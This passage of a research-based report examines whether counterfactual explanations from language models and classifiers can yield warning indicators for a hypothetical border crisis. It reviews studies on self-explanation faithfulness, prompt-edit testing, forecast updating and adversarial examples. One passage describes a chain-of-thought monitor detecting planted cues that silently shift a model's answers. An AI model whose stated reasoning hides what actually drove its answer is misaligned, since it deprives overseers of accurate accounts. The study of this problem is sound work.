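2. The researchers ask it to change the case so that it would have made the opposite prediction. In one version of the test any change will do, and in the other the model must find the smallest change that works.
3. They give the changed case to the same model in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer.

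Validity is the share of cases in which the prediction flips at step 3. To measure minimality, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues calculate how much further the model went than it needed to:

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest case that flips the prediction

They measure distance by dividing the difference in each input by that input's full range and averaging the results, so 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. An excess of 0.5 means the model overshot its own boundary by half that distance. They average the excess only over valid counterfactuals.

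When any change would do, the models were nearly always right about the direction. On the income task, average validity was 97%. But the changes were so large that they revealed little. To bring a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, average validity on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the changes were now too small to flip the prediction. These are o3's results:

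| Task | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change | Found the nearest case, any change | Found the nearest case, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4% | 26% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 18% |

The small distances under "smallest change" make the results look better than they were, because they exclude every counterfactual that failed. Only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were valid in that version of the test, compared with 100% when any change was allowed.

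Either kind of error would spoil an indicator. Suppose a language model had the same decision boundary as the formula for State A. "All eight brigades leave" is a valid counterfactual, since the probability falls to 14%, but an analyst who waited for it would miss the change in output when the second brigade leaves. "One brigade leaves" is a small change, but it leaves the probability at 56% and the output at "attack." An analyst who published it would be telling readers to watch for something that wouldn't alter the judgment.

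Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The pattern persisted when they measured distance in other ways, including one that uses the median absolute deviation as Wachter and colleagues did, and when they worded each request in 20 different ways. Random variation in the answers wasn't the cause. They put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50. Poor arithmetic couldn't explain the pattern either, because the reasoning models picked the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time.

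The reasoning is a better clue. In 30 samples from the larger DeepSeek model, the model calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer. It wrote about the boundary as if the boundary belonged to another model that it couldn't examine. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers along the way, validity on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that training doesn't reward a model for learning how it would answer in a separate conversation.

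The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Developers have released several newer generations of models since then, so the percentages may well be out of date. Among the seven, though, more capable models were not clearly better at the task.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

A later study with some of the same researchers reached a more favorable conclusion. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They asked each model to explain its answer instead of asking for a counterfactual, then measured whether the explanation helped somebody else predict the model's answer to a similar question.

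For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees another real patient who differs in one or two features and guesses what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this for 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors, and calculated:

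gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The gains ranged from 11% for the worst model to 37% for the best. The predictors' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

Despite these averages, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The average gain on this dataset of moral dilemmas was 6%, compared with 43%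 on a dataset about diabetes. Nobody has established whether an assessment of State A would be more like the moral dilemmas or the diabetes questions.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2026 study sorted numbers into broad bands, such as "between 40 and 50 years old," so a predictor mostly needed to know which factors mattered and in which direction. The 2025 study required a model to find the exact point at which its answer would change. Models seem fairly good at the first task and bad at the second. This fits the 97% validity on the income task when a change of any size was allowed, since a model that knows only the direction can always make a large enough change. An analyst could therefore more safely rely on a model for "watch for brigades leaving" than for "watch for two brigades leaving."

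Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models rewrote film reviews or pairs of sentences to try to change their own classification of the text. The share of rewrites that succeeded rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also changed more of the words that people had marked as important.

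The tasks differ, which may explain why this result looks inconsistent with the 2025 study. Replacing "terrible" with "great" is a small edit that takes a film review well past the boundary between negative and positive, whereas an age or a floor area has to change by the right amount. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured each rewrite's distance only from the original, not from the nearest rewrite that would have worked. Model size probably matters most among small models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but with no clear trend among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

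When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence first and then change it, the edits became smaller and closer to what people considered important, but fewer of them changed the model's answer. This should worry anyone designing a template for analysts, because an instruction like "State your linchpin assumptions, then list what would overturn them" is similar and might produce lists that look more like good tradecraft but describe the model less accurately.

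### Reasoning written before the answer

An analyst might do better to read the reasoning a model wrote before its judgment than to ask for an explanation afterwards, but the evidence is mixed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about a passage of text. Step-by-step reasoning improved a predictor's accuracy on another question about the same passage by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4.5 points for explanations written after the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on yes/no questions about general knowledge and found no clear difference between the two kinds of explanation. In that study, either kind helped a strong predictor about half as much as a weak one.

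Much of the benefit from reasoning isn't specific to the model that wrote it. In the first of these studies, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18, so most of what the predictor learned was about the passage.

Training can help, though so far mainly in narrow cases. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-120b and models from the Qwen3 family for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. In one test they planted a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B," and a monitor had to tell from the reasoning whether the cue had changed the answer. The monitor's score rose by 35 points after training, but the gain was only 2 points on more general variations of a question. The improvement also didn't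 carry over to cues that argue against an answer. Indicators that would overturn a judgment also argue against an answer, so this result is discouraging for an analyst who has written "likely to attack" and wants to know what would reverse that judgment.

### Editing the prompt instead of asking

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, investigated more directly what drives a model's behavior. Their system, CHIVE, finds an odd behavior in a model's output, edits the prompt, reruns the model many times and counts how often the behavior returns.

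In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when explaining code that generates random numbers. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min," although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. To test whether the names caused the error, an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, changed them to "a" and "b," and the error appeared in only one of 30 runs. In another case, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "hooked on being accepted." The story remained a comedy when the phrase was "love being accepted." Few analysts would have thought to list a choice of verb as something that might change a judgment.

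Each investigation consists of 5 to 15 experiments of this kind and costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. They leave out edits that fall in between, so their results come from fairly clear cases.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to predict such results about itself. Training on past experiments helped Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B considerably, but only brought them to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations as an outside observer. When they trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. They therefore found no sign that a model has private knowledge of what would change its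 answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did find a small advantage, since a model's own explanations produced gains 2 to 4 percentage points larger than other models' explanations did. Whichever result holds up for newer models, an agency loses little by also asking a second model for indicators.

Training models to write free-form explanations had a worse side effect. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. A list of indicators consists of the same kind of counterfactuals, so it may mislead in the same way.

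Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can make an edit and see its effect, so they don't need to predict it. An agency can do the same if it has the model that drafted its judgment.

### Does news move the model by the right amount?

Before relying on such experiments, an agency would want to know whether language models react sensibly to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents EvolveCast, a test built from questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. Each of its 1,613 items pairs a yes/no question with a news story that appeared later. A model gives its confidence before and after reading the story, and the researchers compare this change with how the website's combined forecast moved over the same period.

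Judged by their stated confidence, the models matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or no change) only 22% to 35% of the time, when guessing would match a third of the time. Their shifts were also too small. When the researchers simply asked whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone, the best model was right 49% of the time. The larger models generally did worse when given every story so far instead of only the latest, and they more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

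The test may be stricter than it looks, because the models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 while the researchers counted even tiny movements by the crowd. A model that stayed at 6 while the crowd moved from 60% to 61% got no credit. The crowd may also have been reacting to something other than the chosen story, because the researchers picked each story by its similarity to a comment on the website. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) adds that EvolveCast doesn't control whether the news makes an outcome more or less likely, and that one story may contain several events.

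The larger problem is that all six models were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They were three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the corresponding Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The results are very little evidence about the models an intelligence agency would use today.

Later work suggests that larger models still have some of this problem. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict someone as evidence came in. Both large and small models departed from Bayes' rule, even when prompted to follow it. In a condition meant to bring out a preference for good stories, they convicted more often when the order of the evidence formed a coherent narrative.

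*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system in which the language model estimates only how likely the new evidence would be under each answer, and a program applies Bayes' rule. The system hides the current probability from the model so that the existing estimate can't influence how the model interprets the evidence. The model's likelihood estimates may still be wrong, even though the program does the arithmetic correctly.

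### Inserting a report and running the model again

These results suggest using the model's answers as candidates and then testing them. Here is a procedure that an analyst could follow for State A:

1. Fix the file of reports, the question, the model version and its settings. Ask for the probabilities of an attack, an exercise and a bluff.
2. Ask the model for developments that would change its estimate, and for the estimate it expects to give after each one. Do this several times, and add candidates from other models and from analysts.
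3. Write each candidate as a short report that resembles the others in the file, with a date and a source.
4. Write neutral reports of the same length and style about something irrelevant, such as State A's harvest.
5. Insert one report at a time and run the model 30 times in new conversations that contain none of its earlier answers. Do the same with the neutral reports.
6. Subtract the average estimate with a neutral report from the average with the candidate.

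The neutral report matters because any extra text can change a model's answer. In EvolveCast, the larger models made more unjustified forecast changes when given more news. Without a neutral report for comparison, an analyst might mistake the effect of a longer file for the effect of the news.

Suppose the procedure gives these invented results:

| Inserted report | Estimate the model expected to give | Average of 30 runs | Shift from neutral |
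|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest figures (neutral) | 64% | 66% | |
| Diplomats return | 40% | 62% | −4 points |
| Two brigades reach their home barracks | 50% | 41% | −25 points |
| Army stockpiles blood | 80% | 84% | +18 points |
| State A sends a list of demands | 60% | 66% | 0 points |

The model predicted that the return of the diplomats would have the largest effect, but it barely changes the estimate, which stays in ODNI's "likely" band. An analyst who had only asked the model would have put it at the top of the list. The two brigades change the judgment to "unlikely." The list of demands has no effect on the probability of an attack, but it may still qualify under standard 4 if the model has moved several points from an exercise to a bluff, so the analyst asks for the probabilities of an attack, an exercise and a bluff.

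If the estimate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard error of about 2 points. The fall of 4 points for the diplomats is then just under two standard errors and could be chance. If an analyst tests 20 candidates that have no effect, about one will probably look significant at that level. More runs would help, and they are cheap. With a file of 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words), testing 20 candidates 30 times each uses 12 million input tokens. At the price Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus, $5 per million, that costs $60 plus the cost of the output.

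The wording of the inserted report is harder to get right. *Hearsay or Fact?* contrasts information that a model has "learned" with the same information attributed to "someone," and reports finding no earlier study that compared the two. For State A, an analyst could insert the withdrawal once as a confirmed satellite observation and once as a rumor. If the estimate falls by 25 points both times, it does not reflect the quality of the source, and the analyst should know that before publishing. The analyst should also vary where the report appears in the file, given what the persuasion games showed about order.

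An inserted report adds later evidence without changing the existing file, so it is much closer to the milestones in Heuer's step 8 than a counterfactual explanation is. The procedure can also roughly test for standard 2. The analyst could insert a clear satellite pass that shows the same eight brigades and see whether the model reports more confidence while its probability stays about the same. The spread of the 30 estimates isn't a substitute for that confidence, since a model can give the same answer every time based on one bad source.

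### What would move the model and what should

The procedure measures how a model responds to a sentence, not the true likelihood ratio of the event that the sentence describes. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes a warning in its forecasting system's instructions that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update." The same warning applies to the shifts in the table.

An analyst can at least see where the model's updates differ from their own. When the two brigades went home, the model's estimate fell from 66% to 41%, so its odds fell from 1.94 to 0.69. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.36 for the withdrawal. The analyst had put that ratio at 0.1, which would lower the same 66% to about 16%. For the blood supplies, the model's implied ratio is about 2.7. An analyst who thinks that armies almost never stockpile blood before an exercise would use a much higher ratio.

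The analyst can use a disagreement like this to choose which entries to examine before signing the judgment, though it doesn't show whether the model or the analyst is right. The model's estimate may account for the possibility of a fake withdrawal, which the analyst forgot, or it may change too little in response to evidence, as the small models' estimates did in EvolveCast. If the estimate barely moves for something that most specialists consider decisive, that is also a reason to distrust the original 64%.

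Past crises could help settle such disagreements. An agency could give the model the file as it stood before an old crisis ended, add the reports that arrived next, and compare the shifts in the model's judgment with how often similar reports preceded attacks. But the model was probably trained on accounts of how the crisis ended. Yuan and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only questions posted after October 2023 and telling the models to ignore anything later than a given date. That instruction doesn't remove what a model has already learned, and newer models would need much more recent questions, which leaves very few border crises to test them on.

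## Does the smallest input change match an event that could be observed?

A language model can read a report of something that hasn't happened yet. Most other models take only numbers. To use a counterfactual change in those numbers as an indicator, an analyst must be able to say what somebody would see if it happened. This can go wrong in four ways:

- The altered input could not occur. One search in the State A example set the input for field hospitals to −0.37.
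- The search changes one input but leaves others alone that would really change with it. The diplomats return, for example, while every other preparation for war stays exactly as it was.
- The search changes something no source can report, such as a faint pattern of pixels in a satellite image.
- The search rewrites the past. "There were six brigades on Tuesday" can't come true if a satellite counted eight.

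### Inputs that could not occur

A counterfactual is plausible if the altered input describes a situation that could occur, and being close to the original doesn't guarantee that. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, mention a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but meaningless. They also show two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. One is a real recording from the dataset, 38.29 away from the original. The other comes from Wachter's method and is only 3.88 away, but it contains a spike that makes it unlike the rest of the data. Keane and colleagues doubt that users would find either one plausible.

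Rounding takes care of rooms and field hospitals. It is harder to deal with an input whose values are all possible but which resembles nothing the model has learned from, so that the model's output there is a guess. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, designed a test for this. Applied to State A, it would work as follows:

1. Find the most similar past standoff that ended without an attack and that the model classified correctly. Its distance from today's case sets the size of the region to examine.
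2. Fill the region with random artificial cases and run the model on each.
3. Keep the cases that the model labels "no attack," and link any two that are very close together.
4. Check whether a chain of links connects each of them to the real standoff. If some remain unconnected, extend the region to more distant standoffs until they connect or their group stops growing.

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual "justified" if such a chain exists. An unjustified one is on an island, a region where the model outputs "no attack" but which no chain connects to a real case of peace. They ran the test on four datasets, one of them with two kinds of model. Between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one island nearby. The 81% figure came from data on whether offenders would reoffend, where about 27% of the artificial cases with the opposite label were unjustified.

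Actual counterfactual programs did better than these figures suggest. Laugel and colleagues tested three programs on the cases at greatest risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby alternatives were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the programs' counterfactuals were justified. The lowest share was 63%, on a small dataset about flowers.

State A's model would pass the test automatically, because logistic regression has no islands. Its "no attack" region is all in one piece, which includes the counterfactual with −0.37 of a field hospital. The test therefore can't show that an input is possible, though it can detect places where a complicated model's predictions aren't supported by its training data.

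### Inputs that change together

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that a model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, while the real outcome may cause those inputs or share a cause with them. The decision by State A's government whether to attack affects the brigades, the diplomats and perhaps the newspapers. If the government called the attack off, several inputs would probably change within a few weeks.

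Suppose that in a realistic stand-down, four brigades leave, the diplomats return and press hostility falls by 0.4. The model's probability of an attack drops from 64% to about 10%. On the scales used earlier, this change has a distance of 2.67. The nearest counterfactual, in which only press hostility changes, has a distance of 0.58, so a search for the smallest change will never return the stand-down.

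A counterfactual that changes only one part of a stand-down can be useful. The parts appear one at a time, and an analyst would like to know which of them is enough to change the judgment. But the search picks the part that requires the smallest change to the input, which may not be the part that usually comes first.

This problem is worse for records that run over time. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of counterfactual methods for classifying such records, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) note that a change at one moment can affect later ones, so a heart trace with a single abrupt peak added isn't believable. Similarly, if a brigade count went 8, 8, 3, 8 over four days, an analyst would suspect that cloud had blocked the satellite's view before believing that five brigades had left and come back.

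### The same search finds adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) shows that essentially the same formula Wachter and colleagues use for counterfactual explanations can also find adversarial examples. In one of the paper's examples, a few stray dots around a handwritten 0 make a program read it as a 5. In another, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has.

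Freiesleben also explains why the search so often produces adversarial examples when the input is an image. Even a small image has hundreds of pixels, and the training images cover a tiny part of the possible combinations. Real images of different things are far apart, so the nearest input with a different label is likely to resemble nothing in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. This happens less often when a model has only a handful of meaningful inputs, as State A's does.

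Suppose a program decides whether a satellite image shows a field hospital. The smallest input change that changes its answer from "no hospital" to "hospital" may be to brighten some scattered pixels slightly. Nothing on the ground corresponds to that change, so nobody can use a satellite to look for it.

Some conflict models have inputs that are even harder to observe. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) forecasts conflict using text-based actor embeddings. Each embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes to represent a party to a conflict. A counterfactual for such a model might lower the fortieth number for a rebel group from 0.31 to 0.24. That number doesn't correspond to any named feature of the group, so no source could report that it had fallen. An analyst would do better to edit the text that the numbers come from and run the model again.

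Researchers disagree about what separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and locate the difference in what the inputs mean to people. Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a perfect image classifier. A search could still find the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, such as a 9 that looks a lot like the original 3, but the classifier would be right to call it a 9. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be the closest alternative, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

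An analyst needs a counterfactual that passes both tests. A collector has to understand what the changed input means, and the changed case has to belong in the other class. The first is easy to check by reading the counterfactual. The second is harder to check, because less hostile press coverage can change the model's output without changing State A's plans. In that case, "press hostility falls by just over 0.7" is an adversarial example, even though it is readable and nobody meant to fool the model.

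Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, measured how similar the results of the two kinds of search are. They proved that, for a linear score like State A's, Wachter's method and two well-known attacks return exactly the same point under certain settings. They then ran counterfactual programs and attacks on data about incomes and criminal defendants, and compared which features each changed most. The rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same type, where 1 means that both put the features in the same order. But they did not check whether the altered cases were misclassified, so they did not show that the point both searches reach is always wrong by Freiesleben's definition.

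### What people change in an image

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to make the edits themselves. The researchers trained one program to read handwritten digits and another to recognize doodles of five things, such as a helicopter or a pizza. Both were right at least 97% of the time. The researchers then randomly picked 50 digits and 30 doodles that the programs had misclassified.

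Computer science students then saw each image with its correct label and the program's wrong one, and used a simple drawing tool to help the program get it right. Forty-two students worked on the digits and five on the doodles. Half of the digit group was told to make the smallest changes they could. Delaney and colleagues gave the same images to four counterfactual programs, including Wachter's method and the one behind pertinent negatives.

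The students changed much more of each image than three of the four programs did. Telling them to make the smallest changes reduced their edits, but not to the programs' level. Their edited digits were also much clearer examples of the right digit. The digit reader's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the students' versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the programs'. A program called Revise did better than the students on one test of whether an image resembles its neighbors in the data.

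One doodle showed a helicopter that the model had taken for a mushroom. The students drew rotor blades on it, a change that an imagery analyst could watch for. Three of the programs altered a few pixels in ways hard to see, and Revise found no answer. The students also added marks more often than they erased them, much as a warning analyst lists things that might appear, such as a field hospital.

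Some of the difference may come from the task. The students probably couldn't tell how large an edit the program needed, and a person who doesn't know where a boundary is can go well past it to be safe. Several language models also went well past the boundary when any change was acceptable. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the students' edits of an image before comparing them with the programs' edits, which could have removed individual oddities and made the result look more typical.

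Larger edits would not necessarily make better indicators either. The equivalent of a clear, typical 5 is a complete stand-down, with every brigade home and the embassy open. That would be unmistakable, but it would come too late to be useful, because the policymaker would already have read about it in the newspaper. The students' edits help an analyst choose what to watch for, but they are a poor guide to how much of it should change the judgment.

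### Changing the past to change a forecast

Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the method to models that predict a series of future values. Their program, ForecastCF, works in four steps:

1. The user sets an upper and a lower limit for each future date, such as weekly sales that rise steadily.
2. The program runs the forecasting model on the real record and finds the dates on which the forecast is outside the limits.
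3. It adjusts the past values in whatever direction brings those forecasts closer to the limits, and ignores dates that are already inside.
4. It repeats this until the whole forecast fits or it has made 100 attempts.

Unlike Wachter's formula, the total that ForecastCF minimizes has no term for distance from the real record. The changes tend to stay small because the program starts from that record and stops as soon as the forecast is inside the limits. On six datasets and four models, between 56% and 100% of the forecast values ended up inside the limits. Wang and colleagues found that the program had to change more of the past to get more of the forecast inside them.

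Wang and colleagues' main example uses 14 days of sales to forecast the next 12. To get a rising forecast, ForecastCF lowers sales in the first week and raises them from day 9. They suggest that a company could produce this pattern by charging higher prices early on and then running a marketing campaign. But the 14 days are already over, so the company could only try the same pattern in the next fortnight and hope that the model responds the same way.

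It may not, as a small invented model for State A shows. The model forecasts next week's brigade count by assuming that the latest weekly change will repeat. The count was six last week and is eight now, so the forecast is ten. The analyst wants to know what would bring the forecast down to six:

| | Previous count | Latest count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Counterfactual: this week's count is different | 6 | 6 | 6 |
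| New observation next week | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The counterfactual lowers today's count from eight to six. But if a single brigade leaves next week, the model will extrapolate the drop and forecast six for the week after. An analyst who turned the counterfactual into "watch for the count to fall to six" would wait for two brigades to leave, when one departure would be enough to change the judgment. To avoid this, the analyst could lock every value already on record, add next week's count as a new input, and search only over changes to that input.

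Models that learn from lists of dated events raise a similar difficulty. *CoDy* (2024) explains a predicted event by finding past events without which the model would not have predicted it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning*, look for the smallest set of past events behind a forecast. In their example, an earthquake forecast might depend on a magnitude 5 earthquake five days ago and a magnitude 4 earthquake thirty days ago. They found that a set chosen only because removing it spoils the forecast can predict worse than the events left out, so they also require the model to predict nearly as well from the selected events alone.

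An analyst cannot watch for a change to a past event, such as last week's earthquake not having happened. Counterfactual explanations that change past events help the analyst decide which old reports to check again, which is Heuer's step 6.

Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, come closer to indicators. Some of their data records who did what to whom and when. From such records, a model might predict which country a government will consult next. The user names a different country, and the program looks for one or two edits to earlier events that would make the model predict it. When one of the model's rules for predicting that country has all but one of its conditions met, the program proposes an event that would meet the remaining condition, then reruns the model to check. With a limit of 32 proposals, using the rules raised the success rate by 60 to 83 percentage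 points on two datasets.

Their program can make five kinds of edit, and only one of them resembles an indicator. The examples here are invented:

| Edit | Example | What an analyst could do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an event | State A never made the threat | Check the source |
| Change a party | Another country made the threat | Check the source |
| Change the type of event | The "threat" was a request | Check the translation |
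| Change the date | The threat came a week later | Check the date |
| Insert an event | State A offers talks | Watch for it, if the date is still to come |

In one of Yu and Ha's cases, moving the date of a stated intent to negotiate changed the predicted consultation partner. An analyst learns from this that the model is sensitive to timing, but gets no event to watch for. Yu and Ha allow only edits dated before the moment they are forecasting. If that moment is 30 days away, an analyst could restrict the program to inserting events between today and then, and every result would be a future development with a date and named parties. Someone would still have to judge whether each development could really happen, which Yu and Ha say takes expert judgment or additional rules about the subject.

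### What realism costs

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that most of these faults come from searching without restrictions. The simplest remedy is to write the restrictions down. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) does this for records of business processes, in which some steps can only follow others. Users state the rules in a formal language, and the program produces only sequences that obey them. For State A, a rule might be that an embassy can't reopen before it has closed. The program can still produce an impossible sequence if nobody thought to write a rule against it.

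Another remedy is to train a second program to recognize realistic inputs. Dantas, Marcos and Ienco (2023), in *Towards Explainable Land Cover Mapping*, did this for satellite images. A classifier reads a year of vegetation measurements for a small plot in Burkina Faso and decides whether it is forest, shrubland, a crop or something else. One network alters the measurements to change the classifier's answer, while another tries to tell altered records from real ones. A third element rewards changes that are small and confined to one part of the year. Dantas and colleagues also removed these elements in turn:

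| Version | Changed the classifier's answer | Average total change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 43.8% | 0.76 |
| Without the check for realism | 83.7% | 1.69 |
| Without the reward for short, small changes | 99.6% | 23.3 |

The complete method, which includes a check for realism, failed to change the answer more than half the time, but its results looked real. After the changes, a separate anomaly detector flagged 164 records that had previously looked normal, compared with 4,338 when the method ran without the check.

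Real records are farther from the original input than artificial ones, as the brain recordings showed. Wang and colleagues also compared ForecastCF with a simple method that picked a real series from the training data that had been followed by roughly the desired values. The real series was farther from the original on every dataset, and the model's forecasts from it fell within the limits less often.

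Using a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, doesn't remove the link between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a counterfactual program and an attack that both use generative models solve the same problem if they share the same model and every feature may be changed. Revise, which also uses a generative model, failed on many of the doodles and left the digit reader with an average confidence of only 0.33 in the correct label, the lowest of the four programs.

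A search can also change named concepts, such as tents or vehicles, instead of pixels. The inputs to State A's model are already concepts of this kind (brigades, hospitals and diplomats). An analyst can read every counterfactual from such a search, but the search can't reveal a dependence on anything outside the list of concepts. If the program that tallies brigades counts shadows as vehicles, no counterfactual about brigades will show the error.

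The satellite study comes closest to producing what a collector needs. To change a classification from shrubland to forest, the method adds vegetation between July and October, a change in a specific place and period that a satellite would record. However, the researchers had replaced measurements hidden by cloud, so the method may have altered some values that no satellite recorded. *Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of explanation methods for satellite data, describes counterfactual methods as less common in this field, so there are few other results to compare with those of the satellite study.

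The change also concerns a year that is over, but that hardly matters here, because an analyst who doubts the label can look at the same plot again from July to October in a later year. Border standoffs don't recur on a schedule, so for State A an analyst would have to work out when each change might happen, where it would be visible and which source would report it. A counterfactual search provides none of that information unless somebody has built it into the inputs.

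## Do the indicators hold when the model, the world or the adversary changes?

Readers may have to rely on an indicator list for three months after it is published. In that time, the agency may retrain the model, and State A's government may change its plans or learn what the analysts are watching for. A counterfactual search does not account for these changes because it uses one model and one day's data.

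### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

Model multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases. Suppose the agency refits State A's model to a slightly different sample of past standoffs. The new version is as accurate as the old one, but it gives each brigade a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3 and each point of press hostility a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.8. Both versions predict an attack today, but they differ on what would change the prediction:

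| Change | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 65% |
| Press hostility falls by 0.75 | 49% | 37% |
| Two brigades leave | 49% | 55% |
| Four brigades leave | 35% | 45% |
| Diplomats return | 35% | 35% |

"Two brigades leave" flips the old model's judgment but not the new one's, although nothing has happened at the border. The nearest counterfactuals are the most exposed to this because they lie just past the boundary, where a small shift can put them back on the wrong side. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) proves that, for boundaries that shift at random, the smaller the change a counterfactual makes, the more likely it is to fail after an update. A search for the smallest change therefore tends to pick fragile indicators.

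In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared two nearest-point searches with one that stays close to real data. They used two sets of credit records and tested each counterfactual on other models of similar accuracy. The counterfactuals close to real data remained valid more often in almost every comparison, but were farther from the original case. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model of the data, these counterfactuals would be less than twice as far away as the nearest ones, although they expect the gap to be larger in practice.

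### How many counterfactuals stop working

Rawal and colleagues also measured failures. They trained a model on old data, computed counterfactuals, trained the same type of model on newer data and counted the counterfactuals that no longer worked. One pair of datasets came from US bail decisions in 1978 and 1980. Another was a set of German credit records before and after somebody corrected its coding errors. These are the failure rates for Wachter's method:

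| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Credit, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | under 1% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | under 1% | 24% |
| Larger neural network | under 1% | 0% |

The logistic regression for bail went from 94% to 95% accuracy between 1978 and 1980, while 98% of its counterfactuals failed. An agency that monitors only accuracy would not notice the failures. State A's model is also a logistic regression, but we can't use the table to predict how its indicators would fare, because the safest type of model for one dataset was among the worst for the other.

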